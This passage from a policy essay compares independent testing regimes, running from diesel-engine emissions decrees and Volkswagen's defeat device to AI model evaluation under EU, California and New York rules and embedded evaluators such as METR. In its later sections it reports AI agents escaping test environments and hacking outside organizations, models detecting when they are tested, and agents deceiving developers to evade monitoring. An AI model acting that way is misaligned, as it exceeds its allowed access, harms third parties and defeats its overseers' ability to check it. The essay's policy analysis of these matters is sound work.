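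| Check | Who chose the checker | Who paid | What the checker worked from | Repeat checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PwC at Facebook | Facebook | Facebook | Criteria set by Facebook's managers | None known |
| Guidehouse on housing ads | Meta, with the Justice Department's consent | Meta | Totals for each ad and a trial on made-up data | None known |
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | The factory | Its own samples, if it took any | None |
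| Gujarat, new system | Researchers, at random | A central fund | Its own samples | 20% of readings |

Who chooses the assessor probably matters more than who pays, because a company that pays a fixed fee to an assessor it can't choose or dismiss has little influence over the report. Gray proposes that the FTC hire and direct assessors while the companies pay. A federal law that restricts how agencies use money from sources other than Congress might prevent this, but she argues that it wouldn't apply when an order makes a company fund a remedy for its own violation. The researchers raised the money for the Gujarat experiment themselves, so it doesn't show how a regulator could fund such a system permanently.

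Regulators need a say in what an assessment covers as well as in who conducts it. In a 2017 case, the FTC accused Upromise, a college savings service, of submitting "impermissibly narrow" assessments. It required advance approval of both the assessor and the assessment's scope and design.

An assessor also needs to see the underlying data. Guidehouse could confirm Meta's arithmetic from totals, but exposing a fault in the sampling took a trial on made-up users. The regulator may need access too. A 2014 order against the auto lender Consumer Portfolio Services gave FTC staff access to the outside monitor's employees and working papers, so the staff could see the basis for the monitor's conclusions. Similar questions about access arise for the outside evaluators now working inside some AI companies.

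Repeat checks may be the cheapest improvement. If an auditor files false reports on ten factories and each has a 20% chance of a repeat check, the chance that at least one gets checked is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If an assessor has a single large client, a second tester needs to repeat a random selection of the individual tests instead. In Gujarat, the whole package cost about $1,300 per factory, including the factories' spending on pollution equipment, and Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the benefits at $7,300.

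Publication lets outsiders do some of the checking. The FTC has traditionally published companies' own compliance reports in full but the independent assessments with heavy redactions, and Gray says the legal basis for the difference is unclear. She argues that fuller publication would discourage assessors from relying too much on management's word, because their reputations would suffer if they did. In its public account of Protiviti's findings, the FTC blacked out even the number of gaps in Meta's privacy program. Companies can fairly object to publishing details that would help hackers or competitors, but that number would be of little use to either.

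## Has testing ordered in a decree ever become a general rule?

It has, for diesel truck engines. In 1998, seven manufacturers settled lawsuits by agreeing to new emissions tests, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later wrote much the same tests into rules for every manufacturer. The rules took almost a decade to come into force, and one of the tests turned out to exclude most truck driving.

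### How engines passed the test and polluted on the highway

Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that contribute to smog and can cause breathing problems. A manufacturer needs an EPA certificate for each type of engine it sells in the US. To get one in the 1990s, it had to show that the engine met the NOx limit on the Federal Test Procedure, a 20-minute laboratory test. According to the Department of Justice's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement with Diesel Engine Industry* (1998), many engines passed this test but on the highway emitted up to three times the limit.

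The cause was software that controlled when the engine injected fuel. Injecting earlier saves fuel but produces more NOx. DieselNet, a technical reference site, reports that the software switched to a fuel-saving, high-NOx mode during highway driving. The laboratory test missed this because it covered only speeds of 35 to 40 miles per hour, according to Transport Topics' *EPA Fines Engine Makers*, while NOx emissions were worst at steady highway speeds.

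The government called the software a "defeat device". Volvo's 1998 settlement, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Consent Decree*, defines this as a design feature that makes the emission controls less effective in conditions that are reasonably likely in normal driving. The definition has exceptions for cases where:

- the official test substantially includes those conditions
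- the feature protects the vehicle against damage or an accident
- the engine needs the feature only to start.

The first exception makes sense because any extra pollution would show up in the test result. The definition applies even if the software doesn't detect a test and the manufacturer doesn't intend to cheat, so a regulator can focus on what the engine does on the road.

The manufacturers denied breaking the law. Volvo said it had fully disclosed its emission controls to the EPA and couldn't remove the disputed software immediately without damaging its engines. Transport Topics' *'EPA Betrayed Us'* reports that the companies felt betrayed by the agency.

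### What the manufacturers agreed to

The seven companies made 95% of the heavy-duty diesel engines sold in the US, and the case covered about 1.3 million engines. These were the penalties:

| Company | Civil penalty |
|---|---|
| Caterpillar | $25 million |
| Cummins | $25 million |
| Mack and Renault | $13 million |
| Detroit Diesel | $12.5 million |
| Volvo | $5 million |
| Navistar | $2.9 million |
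| Total | $83.4 million |

The Federal Register (1998) gives the fines for Mack and Renault, Detroit Diesel and Navistar. Those for Caterpillar and Cummins follow from the total and from the $25 million maximum reported in Heavy Duty Trucking's *Engine Manufacturers To Pay $83.4 Million in EPA Fines* (1998).

The penalties came to only about $64 per engine. NACAA, an association of state and local air pollution agencies, called the settlement's approach "lenient". But the companies also had to spend much more on cleaner engines, testing and other projects, for an expected total of over $1 billion.

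Most of the companies accepted two new kinds of emission limit. Navistar's published terms include neither, although the company agreed to take part in road testing.

The first new limit applied to a steady-state laboratory test, which the drafters took from a 1997 European proposal. The manufacturer ran the engine at 13 fixed combinations of speed and load. The EPA could choose up to three more, which made it harder to tune an engine to the known points.

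The second was a "not-to-exceed" limit, which applied to almost any driving within a wide range of engine speeds and loads, with no set route or cycle. A tester averaged emissions over at least 30 seconds and compared the result with the limit.

The limits tightened in stages. Volvo's schedule for its smaller truck engines and its bus engines is below, in grams of NOx per horsepower-hour, a unit of the work an engine does:

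| Engines built from | Federal Test Procedure | Steady-state test | Not-to-exceed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1998 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| July 1999 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.25 |
| January 2000 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| October 2002 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 3.0 |

The figure in the last row also includes certain hydrocarbons, so it is even stricter than it looks. Until then, Volvo could keep using some of the disputed software within limits. The public couldn't properly judge this concession because the parties filed most of the technical details under seal.

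### Testing trucks on the road

The decree also required Volvo to test trucks in use, alone or with the other manufacturers. Volvo first had to find out how accurate portable instruments were and develop test routes for city, suburban and highway driving. It then had to measure older engines for comparison and check new ones. It had to spend $450,000 on the program and couldn't skip the road tests by arguing that the instruments weren't good enough.

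Several rules made the results harder to manipulate:

- The government chose which types of engine to test, generally three for each model year.
- Volvo had to test at least four vehicles of each type, from at least two sources, and pick them at random within a fleet.
- The EPA had to approve any maintenance before a test.
- Drivers couldn't know which measurements the testers were taking.
- Volvo had to report the second-by-second data every month, and the government could watch any test.

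The decree also set out what to do about a borderline result. If one engine appeared to exceed the limit by a set margin, whoever ran the test had to repeat it at least nine times. If the average was still too high, Volvo generally had to test at least ten more engines to estimate how many had the same fault. It then owed up to $500 for each faulty engine, but could reduce the bill by fixing them. Meta's ceilings on age errors need similar rules.

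Other parts were weaker. Volvo's "compliance auditor" had to be a Volvo employee, but reported directly to the chief executive and sent the government quarterly reports that nobody else at Volvo had reviewed. Volvo would have owed only about $163,000 in preset penalties for missing a required road test for a whole year, though the government could also have sought other remedies.

The auditor's independence mattered less than it would in a privacy case, because the EPA could test the engines itself. The agency later reached at least two agreements with Cummins over alleged violations of the company's decree (EPA, *Cummins Engine Company Diesel Engine Clean Air Act Settlement*).

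### From seven companies to every manufacturer

The decree allowed the EPA to enforce the new limits largely as if they were regulations. It also provided that if the EPA adopted one of the limits as a general rule, Volvo would no longer owe the decree's penalties for missing that limit on engines built after the rule took effect.

The general rules arrived in stages:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
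| October 1998 | The companies and the government file the decrees |
| October 2000 | The EPA adopts the steady-state and not-to-exceed tests for all manufacturers |
| 2001 | The EPA adopts a much stricter NOx limit of 0.2 grams |
| October 2002 | The decrees' strictest limits take effect |
| 2005 | The EPA sets up a road-testing program that manufacturers run |
| 2007 | The new tests and limits begin to apply to all manufacturers |
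| 2010 | The 0.2-gram limit is fully in force |

The regulations in the eCFR still apply the steady-state test to heavy-duty diesel engines from 2007 onward. Hamady and Duncan (2019), two EPA officials, date the road-testing program to 2005. The EPA also extended not-to-exceed testing to ship engines and to off-road machines such as construction equipment, according to DieselNet's *NTE (Not-To-Exceed) Testing*.

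The decrees made the companies meet the EPA's 2004 limit 15 months early, by October 2002. Caterpillar and Detroit Diesel asked the court to delay that deadline, but the court refused less than a month before it took effect, according to the EPA.

Volvo's duty to certify engines to the decree's limits could end by December 2004, but the general rule's tests didn't apply to everyone until the 2007 models. Federal law could therefore have left new truck engines without a not-to-exceed limit for roughly two model years. A decree meant to apply until a general rule replaces it should last until that rule takes effect.

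### A test that skipped most of the driving

Once the rules were in force, researchers could compare the official road results with everything the instruments had recorded. Posada, Badshah and Rodriguez (2020), in *In-Use NOx Emissions and Compliance Evaluation for Modern Heavy-Duty Vehicles*, describe an analysis of 160 road tests from the manufacturers' program. The engines had to meet a laboratory limit of 0.2 grams:

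| What the analysis counted | Average NOx, in grams per horsepower-hour |
|---|---|
| Only driving that qualified for the not-to-exceed test | 0.18 |
| All driving | 0.42 |
| City driving | about 1.0 |

Trucks that looked clean in the official results emitted more than twice the laboratory limit overall and about five times the limit in cities, where many people breathe the exhaust.

The official results looked better because the test excluded:

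- low engine speeds
- anything below 30% of the engine's maximum torque or power
- exhaust cooler than 250°C
- some cold-engine conditions
- high altitude, very hot weather and very humid air
- any stretch of otherwise valid driving shorter than 30 seconds.

According to DieselNet, less than 10% of the data from a typical test counted, or under 48 minutes of an eight-hour shift. A delivery truck that stopped every few hundred yards might produce hardly any valid data.

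The temperature exclusion was especially damaging because it left out the conditions in which a truck's emission controls were most likely to fail. Modern trucks clean their exhaust with equipment that works poorly when the exhaust is cool, as happens when a truck idles or crawls through traffic. Driving at low load could produce more than half of a truck's NOx over a working day.

Volvo's decree didn't exclude cool exhaust from its not-to-exceed zone. The decrees' drafters were mainly thinking about long-haul trucks, and the new exhaust-cleaning equipment came later. The general rule applied to far more companies, but in this respect it was easier to satisfy than the decree.

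Counting all driving wouldn't have been enough. The road test allowed up to 0.45 grams, because it added one margin to the laboratory limit and another for instrument error. The average truck emitted 0.42 grams across all driving, just within that limit. Posada and colleagues at the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, concluded that removing most of the exclusions would still give manufacturers too little reason to clean up city driving. A regulator needs to look at city driving separately, because averaging it with cleaner highway driving will conceal high city emissions.

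They also found that 11 American trucks emitted 1.4 times as much NOx as five European ones for the same work, and that the American trucks' emissions rose more sharply in cities. Europe's road test requires set amounts of city, rural and highway driving, and independent organizations run it. In the US, the manufacturers run the tests, although the EPA chooses the engine types. A comparison of 16 trucks can't show which of these differences matters most, and the trucks also had to meet different limits.

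The rules still did a lot of good. The laboratory limit fell from 4.0 grams in 1998 to 0.2 in 2010, and trucks averaged 0.42 grams on the road, about a tenth of the 1998 limit. The stricter limit probably explains much of the improvement, but without road tests nobody would have known how far trucks still exceeded it on the road.

### Replacing the test

The EPA dropped the not-to-exceed test for trucks in a January 2023 rule (GAO, *Control of Air Pollution from New Motor Vehicles*, 2023). Starting with the 2027 models, testers must average emissions over overlapping time windows and sort the windows into two groups, one for idling and one for other driving. The new method covers much more driving, according to ICCT (2023). The rule also adds a laboratory test at low load. By the time these changes apply, the flawed test will have been in use for about 20 years.

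In July 2026, the EPA proposed to loosen parts of the 2023 rule. Its *Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties* (2026) estimates that the changes would save $12 billion and keep nearly 90% of the NOx reductions. *EPA taps brakes on Biden-era truck pollution rule* (Guillén and Anchondo, 2026) reports that the proposal leaves the numerical limits unchanged. In comments published by the California Attorney General (2026), states and cities object that the proposal would increase pollution. Truck owners were still waiting for the final version in mid-November, according to *What fleets need to know about EPA's proposed 2027 NOx rule changes* (Clark, 2026).

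A general rule can therefore change with politics, as an FTC order can. But the EPA has to publish a proposal and respond to outside objections before it changes a rule, while the FTC cancelled Rytr's order in a proceeding with no opposing party.

### How road tests caught Volkswagen

The truck rules didn't create a similar road-testing program for passenger cars. Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the US that passed the laboratory test, and for years regulators didn't notice that the cars polluted more on the road.

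The ICCT hired West Virginia University to test three diesel cars in California. The university's engineers had helped develop portable instruments for the 1998 decrees. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* describes how the team measured emissions on varied routes and drove one car almost 4,000 kilometers, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. Two of the cars also went through laboratory tests at the California Air Resources Board, the state's air pollution regulator.

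The results, published in 2014, found that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal NOx limit on the road and a second emitted 5 to 20 times as much as allowed. The third car, a BMW, was generally within the limit. The road tests showed a gap that Volkswagen had to explain, though they didn't reveal the software. The company blamed technical problems and recalled cars, but California's regulators retested them and found emissions still too high. In September 2015, after regulators made clear that they wouldn't certify its 2016 diesel models without an explanation, Volkswagen admitted that it had used the software.

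The software used information such as the steering wheel's position, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running to detect when the car was in a laboratory, and then turned the emission controls fully on. The 1998 truck engines had responded to highway conditions, but Volkswagen's cars detected the test itself, a problem that now also arises with AI models.

Volkswagen settled with the US government in several decrees. The first, which a court approved in October 2016, covered nearly 500,000 cars with 2.0-liter engines. Volkswagen had to offer to buy them back, and it could offer owners a repair instead only if the EPA and California approved it. It had to buy back or repair at least 85% of the cars by June 2019 or pay more. Regulators accepted repairs that greatly reduced emissions but didn't meet the cars' original legal limit, presumably because a full repair wasn't practical.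 A 2017 decree set similar terms for about 80,000 cars with larger engines, some of which Volkswagen could repair fully.

Another 2017 decree dealt with the company's future behavior. Volkswagen paid a $1.45 billion civil penalty and had to:

- test new cars on the road with portable instruments
- separate the staff who tested cars for certification from those who developed them
- accept an independent compliance auditor for three years.

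The auditor was Larry Thompson, a former US deputy attorney general, who also monitored the company under its criminal plea agreement. He was much more independent than Volvo's auditor, who was a Volvo employee.

These duties don't seem to have become a general US rule. A week after the scandal broke, the EPA told all carmakers that it would add tests under other driving conditions, using a power it already had. The European Union began to require road tests for new car models in 2017, but had started work on them before the scandal.

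### Why the truck tests spread

The EPA already regulated every engine manufacturer and could refuse to certify an engine. Once the decrees had shown that the new tests were workable, the agency could require them of all manufacturers under existing law. The FTC would find it harder to do the same with Rite Aid's tests, because its procedure for making general rules is much slower and it doesn't license face recognition systems.

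Everyone also agreed on what to measure. Two laboratories testing the same exhaust should find about the same amount of NOx. The parties could still argue about which driving conditions should count, and the not-to-exceed test shows how much that choice can change the result.

Portable instruments made it possible to measure NOx outside the laboratory. The decrees required the companies to help pay for evaluating the instruments and working out how to use them, so the EPA could build on that work when it wrote its road-testing program.

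Finally, the companies had reason to want the same rules for their rivals. Cleaner engines can cost more and burn more fuel, so a company is at a disadvantage if its competitors don't have to build them. Volvo's decree stated that one set of limits, for hard acceleration, should be the same for all the settling companies, apparently except Navistar. Under the decree, the court also had to consider how settling a dispute with Volvo would affect the others. Meta has made a similar argument about TikTok and YouTube.

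The Volkswagen case involved the same regulator and pollutant and had better instruments, but its decrees bound only one group of companies. Most other carmakers sold few diesel cars in the US and had little to gain from a new testing duty. That may help explain why Volkswagen's road tests didn't become a general rule. The EPA also already had the power to test cars, which made a new rule less urgent.

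The decrees may not fully explain the truck rules. The steady-state test already existed as a European proposal, and the EPA might have adopted it without a lawsuit. But in 1998 the agency got companies with most of the market to start using the new tests within months, about eight years before it could require them of all manufacturers.

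## What testing do current rules require of general-purpose AI models?

The EPA's emissions rules specified which tests every engine manufacturer had to run and what results it had to reach. No current law specifies both tests and results for general-purpose AI models. The EU and California require the largest developers to assess their models for severe risks, and New York will do the same from January 1, 2027. But developers choose most of the tests and largely decide what counts as a bad result. The US federal government relies mainly on access that companies grant voluntarily, although it has also forced one company to withdraw two models.

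### The EU's duty to evaluate

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate such a model using up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The developer must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

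The Act doesn't list the tests. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign, as Meta chose not to in 2025, has to show the Commission that it complies with the Act in some other way. Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a developer has to:

- assess the risk of harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
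- define in advance how much risk it will accept
- use qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed or it has searched and found nobody suitable
- send a report on the model to the Commission's AI Office, normally by the time of release
- hold back, restrict or withdraw the model if the risk is unacceptable.

The duty to hold back a model resembles the shutdown duty in Rite Aid's order and has the same weakness, because the company makes the first decision using its own tests. The developer also decides what counts as "acceptable". But the AI Office receives the report automatically, while the FTC would have had to ask Rite Aid for its test results.

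The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026.

The maximum fine is 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The same maximum applies if a developer refuses to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

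### The Commission's first cases

In summer 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke out of testing environments at OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and that an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations.

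Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. According to a Euronews report that Constantin cites, the office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the office's requests to developers covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

The European Commission could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026, or the start could slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission hasn't found that either company broke the law.

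The Commission may struggle to do so, because the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and both incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but Stanciuc notes that legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers such failures. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. That might help the Commission, although neither company seems to have intended to test its agents on other people's computers.

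The dispute shows a problem with any evaluation mandate that applies only at release. Testing a model's ability to hack can itself be dangerous, and such a mandate could give developers a reason to run the test while leaving its safety unregulated.

### California and New York let developers write the test

California's governor signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, and it took effect in January 2026. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, and the two sides then agreed on an amended version, which she signed in March 2026. The amendments brought the act into line with California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*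 (2026) explains.

Both laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. Most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The text of the RAISE Act published by the New York State Senate requires those developers to:

- publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they test for catastrophic risks, which results would concern them, and how they use outside evaluators
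- follow that framework and review it every year
- publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results by the time they release a new model
- send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from their own internal use of their models, normally every three months.

A risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few specific things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. A model that gave bad medical advice to thousands of people, one at a time, would fall outside the definition even if it did more harm in total.

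Neither law requires a third party to test the model. Under the New York text, the framework has to describe how the developer uses third parties, and the report on each model has to disclose how far they were involved. A developer could perhaps comply by disclosing that no third party was involved.

The laws also don't forbid a developer to release a model after a bad test result, but a developer breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own framework. Suppose a framework promises to delay the release of any model that can plan and carry out a major cyberattack without help. If the developer's tests show that a model can do this and the developer releases it anyway, the attorney general can sue. If the framework promises only that senior managers will "consider" the result, the attorney general has very little to enforce.

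Gray found a similar weakness in Facebook's and Google's privacy assessments. A developer can even weaken its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. Publication at least lets critics, customers and competitors notice the change.

New York's legislature originally went further, passing a bill in June 2025 that would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". In a memorandum quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Her objection has some merit, because a judge might have found the ban as hard to enforce as the LabMD order. But the state could have defined the forbidden risk more precisely instead of dropping the ban.

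Both laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. This prohibition works somewhat like the substantiation clauses in the Workado and IntelliVision orders, but a large AI developer can't avoid it by staying silent, because it must publish summaries of its risk assessments.

### Incidents, penalties and staff in New York

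New York will require developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. But New York's definition may be too narrow to cover the hacks of summer 2026. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the hacks aren't known to have injured anyone. An agent that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't occur in a test designed to provoke it.

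The penalties are small for companies of this size. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and California's maximum is $1 million per violation. A developer that failed to publish proper reports for ten models could owe New York up to $28 million. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.14% of revenue, compared with a maximum of 3% in the EU. Private citizens can't sue under the New York law.

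New York is still hiring the people who will enforce the RAISE Act. The AI oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services had just made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The office opened its registration portal on November 10 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce AI law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

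New York's way of funding the office is promising. Large developers have to share its costs but don't choose its staff, much as Gray proposed for FTC assessors. The main gap is that the law doesn't expressly let the office test a model. The office can read what developers send and write rules that require more reporting, but unlike the EPA with truck engines, it has no clear right to repeat a measurement.

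### Voluntary testing, with export controls in reserve

An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the US government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order says it does not require licensing. But on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps amount to a licensing system.

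The Anthropic case shows that the federal government can stop a general-purpose model within days, much faster than the FTC could obtain an order. But the case doesn't give other developers a standard to aim for. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell what a model has to do to pass, or whether two companies with similar results would get similar treatment.

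The government has a specialized testing body, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Participation is voluntary, as in NIST's vendor testing, and CAISI can't block a release.

CAISI doesn't need a developer's permission to test a model that anyone can download. In 2025, NIST published *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which covers models from a Chinese company. When testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. A rule could use a result like this because another laboratory could repeat the test on the same model. But CAISI had no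 limit to compare the 94% with, and no power to make DeepSeek act on the result.

The most recent federal initiative is a self-regulatory accord that technology leaders signed at the White House on September 29, 2026 (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026). The companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The commitments are only morally binding, so a company that breaks one faces no penalty under the accord.

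If a developer announced independent testing and never arranged it, the FTC could still charge the developer with deception, as it has charged companies that broke their own privacy policies. Deception would be easier to prove if the developer had promised a particular test than if it had promised only to work with evaluators.

### The FTC investigates the developers and an evaluator

A day after the accord, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over potential risks to consumers. It had opened the investigation that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the investigation also covers METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and assesses their risks.

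In October the FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for records on safety incidents, privacy policies and the risks of autonomous AI, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* (2026), which followed a report by Axios. Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month.

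The FTC hasn't publicly accused any of these organizations of a violation. It is unclear why the investigation includes METR. The agency may mainly want METR's records about the companies, or it may have questions about METR's own conduct. If evaluators come to expect subpoenas, some might write more cautiously or keep fewer notes. But the investigation could also reveal whether developers gave evaluators accurate information.

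If the FTC brought a case, it could well end in a consent order. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) cites ABC News as saying that FTC investigations can end in civil penalties, but a company usually owes none for a first violation of Section 5. A consent order could require safety tests, outside assessments or secure testing environments.

The FTC would also need a solid legal theory, since it cancelled its order against Rytr after concluding that the complaint hadn't described a violation. A false statement to customers about safety testing would fit deception law well. An AI agent that hacks another business is a harder case under unfairness law, because the FTC would have to show substantial injury to consumers.

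### State attorneys general ask for safeguards

Florida has gone further than the FTC by suing OpenAI. Its attorney general has asked a judge to bar the company and its CEO, Sam Altman, from developing AI models without "third-party guardrails" and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The state accuses OpenAI of spurring young people to commit crimes and acts of violence, and would have to prove its case at trial unless the company settled.

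"Third-party guardrails" could mean that an outsider designs OpenAI's safeguards, tests safeguards that OpenAI designed, or has the power to block a model, and these would be very different orders. A court would also need a specific duty to enforce. A duty to have "adequate" guardrails would probably be too vague, but a court could much more easily check whether OpenAI had let a named laboratory run a fixed set of tests on each new model.

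Florida's request also covers more than most testing clauses do. Rite Aid's clause applied before the company used a system on the public, but Florida wants conditions on *developing* models. Those conditions would cover the period when the agents escaped in 2026. They would also affect research on models that OpenAI might never release, so the state would probably find them harder to justify than a limit on a product that people already use.

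In December 2025, 42 attorneys general sent a letter about harmful chatbot conversations to 13 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) lists several deaths that the letter linked to chatbots, including the suicides of a 14-year-old and a 16-year-old. The attorneys general asked for "robust safety testing", recall procedures and clear warnings, and wanted the companies to commit to changes by January 16, 2026.

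A letter can't compel anyone to test, but it warns companies about a risk, which could make it harder for them to claim later that they didn't know about it. It also shows that interest is broad and bipartisan, as it was in the case that produced Meta's age-assurance limits. A similar coalition could seek a settlement with measurable terms, some of which might be simpler than those for catastrophic risks. For example, testers could count how often a chatbot responds badly to a user who mentions suicide.

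### Evaluators inside the companies

Some developers have begun giving outside evaluators access without being ordered to. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access", an arrangement it compared to banks' resident examiners. The team's six members received company equipment and workspace and could use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require redactions. It also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Accenture, a consulting firm, though evaluators other than METR get less access and more limited rights to publish.

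METR's first major report under this arrangement came out on November 5. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks on the work. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on matters such as test scores and computing power. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

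Readers can check little of the reasoning behind that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a plausible reason, since the report was about how fast the company was advancing, but a right to publish is less useful if the company can remove most of the key evidence.

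Redactions mattered much less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR studied the risk that AI agents inside these companies would act against their developers' wishes. The companies redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. The subject may explain the difference, because evidence about a model's misbehavior is probably less useful to a competitor than evidence about research methods.

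METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. New York's law has a similar safeguard for developers' own documents. A developer that redacts a document must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years, so the attorney general could presumably obtain it.

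An embedded evaluator can also publicly disagree with the developer that hosts it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If a developer's framework imposes duties when a model crosses such a threshold, a finding like this could help a state attorney general prove that the developer didn't follow the framework.

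OpenAI announced similar arrangements in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Its assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which study how AI models behave or work internally. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These evaluators see far more than Guidehouse did when it reviewed Meta's housing ads, and METR refuses payment, which removes one source of pressure. But they differ from bank examiners, who work for a regulator and can't be dismissed by the bank. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and can presumably end the arrangements, so an evaluator that wants to keep its access has some reason to be tactful.

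The arrangements also lack a routine check on the evaluators, like the repeat readings in Gujarat. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI's use of several assessors could provide such a check if two of them examined the same question separately, but not if each studies a different topic.

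### How the regimes compare

In the table, "metric" means what the tester has to measure or judge:

| Regime | Metric | Tester | Publication | Duty to stop | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Systemic risk, against levels the developer sets | Developer, usually with outside evaluators under the Code; the Commission can also test | Report to the AI Office; public summary in some cases | Yes, under the Code; the Commission can also order withdrawal | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
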